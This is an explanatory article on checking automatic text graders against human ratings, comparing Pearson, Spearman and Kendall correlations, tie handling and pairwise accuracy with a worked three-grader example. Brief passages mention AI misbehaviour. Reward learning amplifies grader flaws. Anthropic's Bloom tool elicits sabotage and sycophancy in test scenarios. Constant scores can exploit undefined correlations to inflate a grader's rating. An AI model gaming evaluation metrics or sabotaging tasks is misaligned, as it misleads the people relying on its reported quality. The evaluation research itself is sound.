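# Validating automatic graders against human judgment: correlation, accuracy, F1 and error statistics, and why they disagree

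## How an automatic grader is checked against people

An automatic grader is a program that scores or judges an output in place of a person. The output might be a translation, a news summary, an exam answer or a chatbot's reply to a patient. People use graders because human judgment is slow to collect. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, mention one project in which three student annotators needed about ten days to produce 4,200 judgments. A program can produce that many in minutes or hours, and repeat the work whenever a developer changes the model.

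An automatic grader's speed is of little use if its scores are wrong, so its scores have to be compared with those people gave to the same outputs before anyone relies on it. Researchers call this comparison meta-evaluation and usually report the result as an agreement statistic, such as a correlation, an average error or a percentage of matching verdicts. About a dozen of these statistics are in common use. They measure different things, so the ranking of the same graders can change depending on which one is used.

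### Why graders need checking

Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, sort graders into three families. The oldest, which includes BLEU (2002) for machine translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries, scores a text by how many words and word sequences it shares with a reference text written by a person. A good paraphrase can therefore get a low score. The second family, which includes BERTScore, converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measures how close the lists are. These graders handle paraphrase better, but they may still rate a sentence and its negation as similar. In the third family, called "LLM-as-a-judge", a large language model receives instructions, often with a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. Dai and colleagues add another kind, a model trained on human ratings to produce a score directly.

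Besides comparing systems, developers use automatic graders to filter bad examples out of training data, to pick the best of several candidate outputs, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever earns a high score, so a flaw in the grader can cause a flaw in the model.

Automatic graders have flaws, some large enough to reverse a conclusion. Dai and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison in which summaries by the language model GPT-3 got much lower automatic scores than summaries by the best specially trained systems, although people who saw the summaries side by side preferred GPT-3's. Language-model graders have a different weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models graded other models' answers. Each grader understated the accuracy of models stronger than itself. It overstated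 the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Such a grader therefore makes the other models' accuracy look closer to its own than it is, which shrinks the differences between them.

Many researchers who use automatic graders don't check them against people. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1 percent of papers used a language model as a grader. In 2025, 46 percent did, more than the 43 percent that used human evaluation, but only 16 percent of that year's papers compared the grader with people. Over the whole period, 679 papers used such graders and 254 reported a comparison. Another 179 collected both human and machine judgments but never compared them, although in about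 three quarters of these papers, people and the grader had judged at least one of the same qualities. Yang and colleagues used language models to do the counting, and on whether a paper contained a comparison, these models agreed with human readers for 89 percent of a sample of 90 papers, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

### Systems, inputs and scores

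*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the data as scores for N systems on the same M inputs. A system is a model whose outputs the grader scores, and an input is one prompt, document or source sentence. For the output of system $i$ on input $j$, people give a score $z_{ij}$ and the grader gives a score $x_{ij}$. The scores form two tables, each with N rows and M columns, and an agreement statistic reduces the two tables to one number.

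N usually ranges from a few systems to a few dozen, and M ranges from tens of inputs to thousands. SummEval, a widely used data set of news summaries, has 16 systems and 100 articles, for a total of 1,600 summaries. A Chinese-to-English news set from the 2023 round of WMT, the annual machine translation competition, has 16 systems and 376 inputs. People often score several qualities separately. SummEval has four tables of human scores, for coherence, faithfulness to the article, fluency and relevance, and a grader may match one table well and another badly.

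Evaluators also have to decide whether to pool all the cells, compare outputs within each input or each system, or average each system's scores first. A later section covers this choice of grouping. The human score is often an average over people who disagreed, which is also a problem, but for now we can treat it as the truth.

### Judgment scales

Scores come in several forms. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, argue that anyone who reports an agreement statistic should first name the judgment scale, by which they mean the form of the verdict. They distinguish these:

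- a yes-or-no verdict, for instance on whether an answer meets one criterion of a marking scheme;
- a preference between two outputs, with or without the option of a tie;
- a rating on a short scale such as 1 to 5;
- a continuous score;
- a set of labels that includes "cannot assess", for a grader that may decline to answer.

The scale used for judging limits which kinds of agreement can be measured. A preference ranks two outputs but doesn't show whether either is good. A yes-or-no verdict is either right or wrong, and several well-known statistics have the same value on such verdicts. Ratings provide more information, since one can check whether the grader chose the same rating as a person, how many points it was off, and whether it put the outputs in the same order. Continuous scores are unlikely to match exactly, and converting them to pass or fail requires choosing a cut-off.

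The grader and the human raters may also use different scales. BLEU produces a score between 0 and 1, while people may rate from 1 to 5. We can still check whether the two sets of scores rise together, but measuring how far apart they are is meaningful only after converting one scale to the other.

### Four kinds of agreement

There are, roughly, four things for which a statistic can give credit.

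Some statistics measure only whether the grader ranks outputs in the same order as people do, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. These include Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, Somers' D and pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the grader orders as people do. Pearson's correlation measures linear association. It is highest when the grader's scores, plotted against the human scores, lie along a straight rising line, whatever the line's slope or starting point. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) measure, in slightly different ways, how many points the grader's scores are from the human scores. Accuracy, F1 and Cohen's kappa measure whether the grader chooses the right category, such as pass or fail, safe or unsafe. Kappa also discounts the matches two raters would reach by chance.

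A grader can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as researchers who mark exams with language models have found. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports Pearson and Spearman correlations because its purpose is to rank systems. It adds the MAE because a grader that is too strict by a constant amount can still correlate highly with the human marks. It also adds kappa for the decision between pass and fail, since a high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the threshold. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns of the opposite failure, a grader with a low MAE that cannot tell good work from poor. For example, if nearly all the human marks are close to 6 out of 10, a grader that gives everybody a 6 will have a small average error but no ability to rank anyone.

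### The three-grader example

The following sections use a small invented data set to calculate each of the statistics and show how they can conflict. People have rated eight items from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as a pass. Three automatic graders have scored the same items.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
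| Grader A | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Grader B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Grader C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Grader A is lenient. Its lowest score is 3.4, and it scores the two worst items 2.4 points too high. But it ranks the items in the same order as people do, and its score rises by exactly 0.4 for each extra point from people, so the scores lie on a straight line. Grader B is never more than one point off, but it puts some pairs in the wrong order. For example, it scores item 6 below item 5, while people score it above. Grader C uses only two values, so it cannot separate a 1 from a 3 or a 4 from a 5, but it gives the higher value to exactly the three items that people passed.

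A wins on correlation, B on distance and C on pass-fail accuracy. None of these results is a mistake or an artefact. A teacher who wants to hand the marks back to students has reason to choose B, whereas somebody who only needs to know which answer is better than which would be foolish not to take A. For a filter that lets acceptable items through and stops the rest, C is ideal. (Eight items would be far too few to validate a real grader, of course. The example is small so that a reader can check everything by hand.)

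### What researchers report

There are few settled conventions about which statistic to use for which purpose. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on language-model graders and recorded the judgment scale and statistics used in each. Eleven of the papers deal mainly with graded scores, seven with preferences, three with yes-or-no criteria, two with panels of graders, and one with data sets of several types. The choice of statistic loosely follows the scale. Papers on graded scores tend to report correlations, but they differ in which ones. FLASK reports Pearson, Spearman and Kendall, Prometheus reports Pearson, and SEEval switches between two pairs of correlations depending on the benchmark. Among the papers on preferences, MT-Bench reports the rate of agreement with and without ties, PandaLM uses F1, and AlpacaEval uses win rates. CheckEval has its grader answer yes-or-no questions,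 adds up the answers to get a rating, and reports correlations for that rating.

The omissions in these papers may do more harm than the variety. Graders sometimes return a tie, a refusal or an unusable answer, and some authors drop such cases while others count them under one of the valid labels. Almost none present this as a deliberate choice. The choice can change the measured accuracy considerably, as Rao and Callison-Burch show with an invented table of 100 items in which both the person and the grader may answer "cannot assess". Accuracy is 0.71 if every item with such an answer is dropped, 0.70 if the answer is counted as a "no", and 0.60 if it is kept as a third category.

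Twenty-four papers is a small sample. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies from between January 2023 and February 2026, in which language models graded diagnoses, clinical notes, counselling replies and the like. The list of statistics in their review includes practically everything named so far, along with several things that do not measure agreement with people at all, such as running time and cost. To get some kind of overview, they gathered results for three of the commonest:

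| Statistic | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation (10 Pearson, 3 Spearman) | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The medians in the table do not show that graders are better at matching labels than at tracking scores, because the rows draw on different tasks, graders and experts, and 0.8 means something different in each row. One study in the review found an agreement rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, which can happen when one rating is so common that two raters would often match by chance. Li and colleagues advise readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately, and they decline to calculate an overall figure for how good the graders are.

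Validation methods already varied before language models were used as graders. Oliva and colleagues looked up how well-known graders were first validated. BLEU was tested with Pearson's correlation over whole systems, ROUGE with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, and BARTScore, a later grader, with Spearman and Kendall. Nearly every grader was introduced with a good correlation on its own data, and the figures are not comparable. Benchmarks for testing graders also use different methods. Of the 15 for summaries that Dai and colleagues tabulate, ten use correlation, five use classification and two check whether the better summary gets the higher score (two of the benchmarks use more than one method). Gao and colleagues point out that even WMT, which many researchers follow, used one grouping for scores of single translations in 2021, three in 2022 and one again in 2023. Official guidance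 is at an early stage. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST asked for comments on a draft about automated tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

Some teams explain their choice of statistic, but their reasons conflict. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80, and then a kappa within one standard deviation of the average for human raters. *Rating Roulette* (2025) rejects plain correlation and accuracy because neither corrects for chance, and instead uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when choosing a grader, because the human labels are treated as the truth and all that matters is how often the grader matches them.

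Papers disagree most sharply over imbalanced data, where one label is much rarer than the other, as is normal in safety testing. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, prefers kappa to F1, arguing that kappa handles imbalance well. *Balanced Accuracy* criticizes kappa because it can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even if the grader does well on the rare cases.

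## Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation

When people and an automatic grader both score items on a scale, researchers usually compare the two sets of scores with a correlation coefficient. The three common ones are Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's. All three range from −1 to 1, but a Pearson value of 1 requires a straight-line relation between the two sets of scores, while Spearman and Kendall values of 1 require only that both sets put the items in the same order.

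### The formulas

Suppose that $n$ outputs have human scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and grader scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar x$. Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar x)(z_i - \bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum (z_i - \bar z)^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies each output's distance from the grader's average by its distance from the human average. The product is positive when both scores fall on the same side of their averages and large when both are far from them, so an extreme output counts much more than a middling one. The denominator is the spread of the two sets of scores, and dividing by it keeps the result between −1 and 1.

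For Grader B in the three-grader example, the products of the grader's and people's distances from their mean scores add up to 14. The squared distances add up to 14.875 for the grader and 18 for people, so the Pearson correlation is 14 / √(14.875 × 18) = 0.856. Grader C's correlation is 0.861 and Grader A's is 1.00.

Adding a constant to all of a grader's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves $r$ unchanged, but stretching one part of the scale more than another generally changes it. If Grader B reported the cube of each score, its Pearson correlation would drop from 0.856 to 0.805, even though it would rank the items in the same order.

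Spearman's coefficient, $\rho$, is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. Tied outputs share the average of the places they occupy, so the three items to which Grader C gives a 5 take places 6, 7 and 8 and each get rank 7. Without ties there is a shorter formula, in which $d_i$ is the difference between an output's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The three graders get 1.00, 0.852 and 0.861. (C has the same value under both coefficients because the human ranks in this data set happen to be spaced like the human scores, and ranking a grader that uses two values merely relabels them.)

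Kendall's coefficient, $\tau$, works on pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if the grader and the human raters put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Items 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the example contain no ties. People score them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and Grader B scores them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Of the ten pairs, eight are concordant and two discordant, so $\tau$ is 0.6. A $\tau$ of 0.6 means that the grader puts 80 percent of the pairs in the same order as people do. Spearman's coefficient for the same items is 0.8, but the two coefficients are on different scales, so the higher value doesn't mean better agreement. The full example contains ties, which the variants of $\tau$ handle differently.

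Both rank coefficients stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the grader's scores, including cubes and logarithms. Spearman's $\rho$ penalizes large misplacements more heavily than Kendall's $\tau$ does. Suppose a grader orders ten outputs perfectly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. Nine of the 45 pairs are then discordant and $\tau$ is 0.60, but $\rho$ is only 0.45, because its formula squares rank errors and the worst output is nine places off. If the grader instead swaps five pairs of neighbours, $\tau$ is 0.78 and $\rho$ is 0.94.

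### What a perfect correlation leaves open

Grader A's scores correlate perfectly with the human scores, but with the pass mark at 4 it passes five items where people pass three. Its score is always 3 plus 0.4 times the human score. A grader whose score was always −100 plus 7 times the human score would also get a correlation of 1.00. No correlation coefficient distinguishes either of them from a grader that gives the human score itself. This is harmless for ranking, and anyone who knows the formula can convert the scores back. But correlation alone is not enough to validate a grader for marking or pass-fail decisions, which is why *BenGER* and *Judge's Verdict* also use other measures.

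A grader's scores may also correlate with a quality that the grader does not measure. Dai and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which some graders of summaries correlated highly with human scores for a given quality but were ineffective at measuring it. This can happen when good qualities occur together. If fluent summaries also tend to be relevant, a grader that responds only to fluency will correlate with relevance. That correlation may not hold for a system that writes fluent but irrelevant summaries.

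### Where the coefficients disagree

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) uses two hypothetical graders to show how the coefficients differ. The first grader's scores follow the human scores along a straight line overall, but noise puts many neighbouring outputs in the wrong order. Pearson's coefficient is much higher than Kendall's for this grader, because swapping two nearly equal outputs barely affects the linear fit but counts as a full error in Kendall's, which depends only on the order of each pair. The second grader orders every output correctly, but its scores follow a curve, so Pearson's is much lower than Kendall's. Spearman's lies between the two, close to Pearson's for the first grader and to Kendall's for the second.

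Pearson and Kendall can also disagree about which of two real graders is better. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tried several ways of instructing ChatGPT to rate news summaries. For relevance, one set of instructions asked the model to analyse the summary before rating it, and another gave it a list of evaluation steps and asked for only a number. The first had a higher Pearson correlation with human ratings (0.444 against 0.403) but a lower Kendall correlation (0.305 against 0.327).

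The coefficients differ more when the items are whole systems, because there are so few of them. Sperber, Bojar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks*, compared human scores for speech translation systems with those of two graders: chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference, and COMET, a trained neural model. On one English-to-Japanese task with four systems, chrF had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of 0.20. With four systems and no ties, Spearman is 0.20 only if three neighbouring systems are in reverse order and the fourth is in its proper place at the top or bottom. Kendall's $\tau$ would then be exactly 0. For Pearson to be 0.99, the fourth system's scores must be far from those of the other three, and Sperber and colleagues report that there were often large gaps in accuracy between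 the systems.

On another of their tasks, with five systems, the coefficients disagree about which grader is better. COMET has the higher Pearson correlation (1.00 to 0.99), and chrF has the higher Spearman correlation (0.90 to 0.70). The Spearman gap is small for five systems, because it means that chrF puts one pair in the wrong order and COMET puts two.

### Outlying systems

A single outlier can produce almost any Pearson value. In Deutsch and colleagues' noisy example, adding one output that both people and the grader scored 100 raised Pearson's coefficient to 0.99, while Kendall's was 0.82. Pearson's formula multiplies each point's distances from the two means and sums the products, so the outlier's product makes up nearly all of the sum.

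*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed how much this had affected the validation of translation graders. The study took the systems and human scores from WMT 2019, where most graders that use a reference translation had correlations above 0.8, and removed the outlying systems. It measured each system's distance from the median human score in units of 1.483 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect, and dropped any system more than 2.5 units away. This step deliberately ignored the grader's scores, since a system that stands out only because the grader misjudged it is evidence about the grader and should stay in.

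| Grader | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | English–Kazakh, all 11 systems | Without 2 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The older graders, BLEU, TER and chrF, compare the wording of a translation with a reference, while the newer ESIM and YiSi-1 use a neural network to compare meanings. With all the English–German systems included, the older graders look almost as good as the newer ones. Without the two outliers, the newer ones are clearly better. YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source sentence and needs no reference, has a correlation of 0.92, but only because it gives one very bad system a low score. Among the other systems, its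 scores are unrelated to the human ones. When Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten English–German systems, every grader they examined had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included that bad system.

An outlier can also lower the correlation. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, and its correlation was −0.77; without that system it was 0.13. Removing outliers can therefore hide a gross mistake, so the correlation without them is not necessarily fairer. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before computing Pearson's coefficient, but they warn against reporting only that figure. They also recommend plotting the scores, citing Anscombe's 1973 demonstration that very different patterns of points can have the same correlation. A plot of YiSi-2's English–German scores would have made the problem immediately visible.

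Rank coefficients limit the damage. Among 22 systems there are 231 pairs, and one outlier, however extreme, belongs to only 21 of them.

### A narrow range of quality

Taking away outliers also makes the remaining systems more alike, and this lowers a correlation by itself. Suppose that a grader's score is the human score plus a random error. If the human scores have standard deviation $\sigma_z$ and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the Pearson correlation is

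$$r = \frac{\sigma_z}{\sqrt{\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

With errors of 0.5 points, $r$ is 0.89 when the human scores spread by 1 point but only 0.45 when they spread by a quarter of a point, even though the grader is equally accurate in both cases. Grader B shows the same effect. On the five items that people scored 3 or more, its Pearson correlation drops from 0.856 to 0.60, while its average error hardly changes (0.60 points instead of 0.63). Spearman's coefficient falls by a similar amount, from 0.852 to 0.58, because an error of the same size is more likely to reverse the order of two outputs when they are close in quality.

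The organisers of WMT reported that for seven of 18 language pairs in 2019, the correlation between automatic and human scores fell towards zero or below it as they narrowed the comparison to the best four systems. This alarmed translation researchers because it suggested that graders failed on good translations. Mathur and colleagues tested this by sliding a window of fixed size from the worst systems to the best. The correlations fluctuated at every level of quality, with no consistent decline towards the top. For German–English, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four, although the two groups share three systems. They attribute this to the small number of systems in each window and the closeness of their quality, which in some cases is too similar for human scores to separate reliably.

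*Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) came to a similar conclusion about summaries. Earlier work had found that graders disagree with one another about good summaries. The later paper found that they also disagree about poor and middling ones, and that the width of the range of scores matters, not where the range lies. (This concerns agreement between graders, not between graders and people, but the arithmetic is the same.)

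Correlations from data sets with different spreads of quality are therefore not comparable, and a low correlation on a narrow set is not enough reason to dismiss a grader. But a developer comparing this week's model with last week's is working with a narrow range, and a high correlation over a wide range is little evidence that the grader can tell which of the two is better. Mathur and colleagues examined 1,362 pairs of systems and found that when BLEU rose by one or two points, a typical gain in published papers, human judges saw an improvement only about half the time. For the same reason, Dai and colleagues want people to keep judging the output of the newest summarisation systems, which are presumably close in quality, so that researchers can test whether graders can tell those systems apart.

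### The case for each coefficient

The argument for Pearson is that it accounts for the size of the differences between scores. WMT replaced Spearman with Pearson in 2014 because many of its systems were nearly equal, and Spearman penalised graders harshly for ranking them differently from human judges. Confusing two nearly equal systems is a much smaller error than confusing a good one with a bad one, and Pearson's coefficient reflects this.

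Pearson's coefficient, unlike the rank coefficients, also indicates how much human annotation a grader can save. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) considers an evaluator who wants to know how much better one system is than another, and who has human scores for a few inputs and grader scores for many. The evaluator averages the grader's score differences between the two systems over the many inputs, then uses the human scores to estimate and remove the grader's bias. For a given precision, this saves approximately a share $r^2$ of the human annotation, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the human and grader score differences on the same inputs. The share is $r^2$ because a straight-line prediction from the grader accounts for that much of the variation in the human differences, and human labels are needed only to average out the rest. A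 correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the labels, and one of 0.9 saves about four fifths. Since the procedure corrects for bias, the leniency of a grader such as Grader A doesn't reduce the saving. Even a negative correlation saves labels, so $r^2$ measures the grader's usefulness in this procedure, not its agreement with humans.

Pearson also has experimental support. In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared the three coefficients using 32 graders and 30 sets of human scores. They measured how clearly each coefficient separates two graders, using a test that repeatedly swaps the graders' scores at random, and how well a ranking of all the graders on half of the inputs matches the ranking on the other half. Pearson did best on both measures, followed by Spearman and then Kendall. However, the second measure can make a ranking look stable even when it depends on an outlying system,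 because both halves contain outputs from the same systems. Kendall's values changed least when a grader used a coarser or finer scale.

Rank coefficients are better when only the order matters, when a few extreme outputs could dominate the result, or when there is no reason to think equal steps on the grader's scale match equal steps on the human scale. When both the order and the linear relation matter, Deutsch and colleagues advise reporting Pearson and Kendall together.

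Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used Spearman correlation to validate its evaluation tool Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., *Bloom*, 2025). The tool invents scenarios that might provoke a given behaviour in an AI model, such as sabotage or flattery of a user's delusions, and a language-model grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The team scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared 11 models as graders. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75 and GPT-5 had 0.47. The lowest published value was 0.23, for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The comparison somewhat favours the two Claude models, because the team had refined the grading instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

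Spearman suits a 1-to-10 scale that different graders may use differently, but it does not test whether a grader gets the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more right, and people mostly use Bloom to measure that share. A grader that scored every transcript two points lower than people would have the same Spearman value but report far fewer cases of sabotage. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. They write that agreement in these two groups matters more for their purpose than agreement across the whole range.

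## Tied scores and pairwise accuracy

The formula for Kendall's τ in the previous section works only if no two outputs have the same score. When people or the grader give two outputs the same score, the pair is neither concordant nor discordant. Evaluators have to decide whether to ignore the pair, count it as an error or, if both people and the grader tied the two outputs, count it as a success. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch and colleagues showed that a grader built on GPT-4 ranked first, sixth or fifteenth out of 18 on one set of translations under three different rules for ties. They also proposed the statistic that WMT adopted in 2023 for scores of single translations.

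### Where ties come from

Human scores for translations often tie. WMT collects many of them under a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which expert translators mark the errors in a translation. A minor error usually deducts one point and a major error five, so all error-free translations score 0 and many others share a small whole-number total. In the English–German data from 2022, 53 percent of about 120,000 pairs of translations of the same source text were tied, and in 40 percent of all pairs both translations were error-free. For Chinese–English and English–Russian, 42 and 44 percent of pairs were tied. Ties will probably become more common as translation systems make fewer errors.

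Graders differ widely in how often they give ties. Metric-X and COMET-22, neural models trained to predict human scores, produce long decimals and tied only about 1 percent of the English–German pairs. MaTESe, which detects errors and adds up penalties, tied 72 percent. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 70 percent.

A wide scale does not prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100. In 3,662 of 7,000 pairs, it gave both responses the same score although one was better according to the study's reference verdict. When shown both responses together and asked which was better, GPT-5 chose one in 97.9 percent of these pairs, with 78.5 percent accuracy. It could therefore tell most of the tied responses apart, but it had used the scale too coarsely to give them different scores.

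Other ties are correct. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes pairs where people do not commit to either answer, which a grader should also score as tied, from pairs where people agree that one answer is better, for which a tie discards information. A good agreement statistic should reward ties on the first kind of pair and penalize them on the second.

### Five kinds of pair

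Ties add three kinds of pair to the $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant ones:

- tied by people only ($t_h$);
- tied by the grader only ($t_g$);
- tied by both ($t_{hg}$).

The five counts add up to the total number of pairs, $N = n(n-1)/2$. The three-grader example has eight items, so $N$ is 28. People gave both items the same score in three of these pairs: items 1 and 2, items 4 and 5, and items 7 and 8.

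| | Concordant | Discordant | Tied by people only | Tied by grader only | Tied by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Grader B | 20 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Grader C | 15 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Grader B also ties three pairs, but not the ones people tied. Grader C, which uses only two values, never reverses a pair but ties ten pairs that people ordered.

The variants of τ differ almost entirely in what they do with the three tie counts. The next table gives their formulas, the years in which WMT used them, and their values for the three graders. In the formula for $\tau_c$, $k$ is the number of distinct scores that people used or that the grader used, whichever is smaller. (Deutsch and colleagues print this formula without the 2.)

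| Statistic | Formula | WMT | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | $\frac{n_c - n_d}{N}$ | – | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| $\tau_b$ | $\frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_c+n_d+t_h)(n_c+n_d+t_g)}}$ | 2021–22 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.775 |
| $\tau_c$ | $\frac{2k(n_c - n_d)}{n^2(k-1)}$ | – | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 2010 variant | $\frac{n_c - n_d - t_g}{n_c+n_d+t_g}$ | 2010–12, 2017–20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
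| 2013 variant | $\frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c+n_d}$ | 2013 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2014 variant | $\frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c+n_d+t_g}$ | 2014–16 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | $\frac{n_c + t_{hg}}{N}$ | since 2023 | 1.00 | 0.714 | 0.643 |

B beats C under four of these statistics, and C beats B under the other three. The 2013 variant ignores every tie, so it cannot distinguish Grader C from a perfect grader. The 2010 variant treats a tie by the grader as if it were a reversed pair, which pulls C down to 0.20. Under $\tau_b$, the grader's own ties enter only one of the two factors below the square root, so they cost relatively little. C fails to order 10 of the 25 pairs that people ordered, yet it scores 0.775. (The 2014 variant is one form of Somers' D.)

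Before 2021, WMT's formulas left out all pairs that people had tied, because the organizers did not want to penalize a grader for a small difference in its scores where people saw none. Later they also restricted the comparison to pairs with a large difference in human scores, because the scores came from crowd workers and small differences were unreliable. Deutsch and colleagues argue that ties in the expert MQM scores are much more trustworthy, and that discarding them removes useful evidence about a grader.

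None of the τ formulas in the table gives credit when people and the grader both tie a pair. Such a tie even lowers $\tau_a$, which is why Grader A gets only 0.89 for a perfect ordering. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six outputs that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One grader scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and reverses one. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks the four tied outputs and gets only nine pairs right. The two graders have almost the same $\tau_b$ (0.78 and 0.77), and the 2010, 2013 and 2014 variants give the second a perfect 1. Pairwise accuracy with ties is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

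### Undefined correlations

If either the grader or the human raters give every output the same score, there are no concordant or discordant pairs, and $\tau_b$ becomes zero divided by zero. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are also undefined, because one set of scores has no spread. Statistical software returns "NaN", for "not a number".

A correlation is undefined when the grader gives every output the same score. This hardly ever happens with thousands of outputs, but evaluators often compute a separate correlation for each input, over the 15 or so systems that handled it, and then average the results. In practice they leave undefined values out of the average, so if a grader gives the same score to every output for an input that is hard to grade, that input doesn't count in the grader's evaluation.

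Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this loophole by rounding Metric-X's scores into a small number of equal-width bands. Translations of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank, then tended to get the same score. Many inputs dropped out, and the average $\tau_b$ over the rest was far higher than for the original scores.

This can distort a ranking even when nobody is cheating. On the English–German data, MaTESe had an average $\tau_b$ of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 inputs and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 inputs that MaTESe's average covered, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

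Evaluators could replace undefined correlations with 0, but this would penalize a grader for giving a constant score where people had done the same or nearly so. Pairwise accuracy with ties is never undefined, because it divides by the total number of pairs, which is never zero. *GenRubric* (2026), which tests automatically written marking schemes against experts' schemes, reports pairwise accuracy with ties over the 28 pairs formed by eight responses to each query. It also reports other statistics, including average correlations that still leave out undefined values.

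### What pairwise accuracy rewards

Pairwise accuracy with ties is the share of output pairs on which the grader's verdict matches the human verdict, where the verdict can be that the first output is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. Deutsch and colleagues prefer it to τ partly because it is easy to explain. For readers who want a scale from −1 to 1, they define $\tau_{eq}$ as twice the accuracy minus 1.

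A single accuracy figure can hide whether the errors concern ties or orderings, so they suggest looking at the two separately. Precision is the share of a grader's verdicts of a given kind that are right, and recall is the share of the human verdicts of that kind that the grader finds. For ties,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t_{hg}}{t_{hg}+t_g}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{t_{hg}}{t_{hg}+t_h}$$

and for orderings,

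$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_c}{n_c+n_d+t_h}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{n_c}{n_c+n_d+t_g}$$

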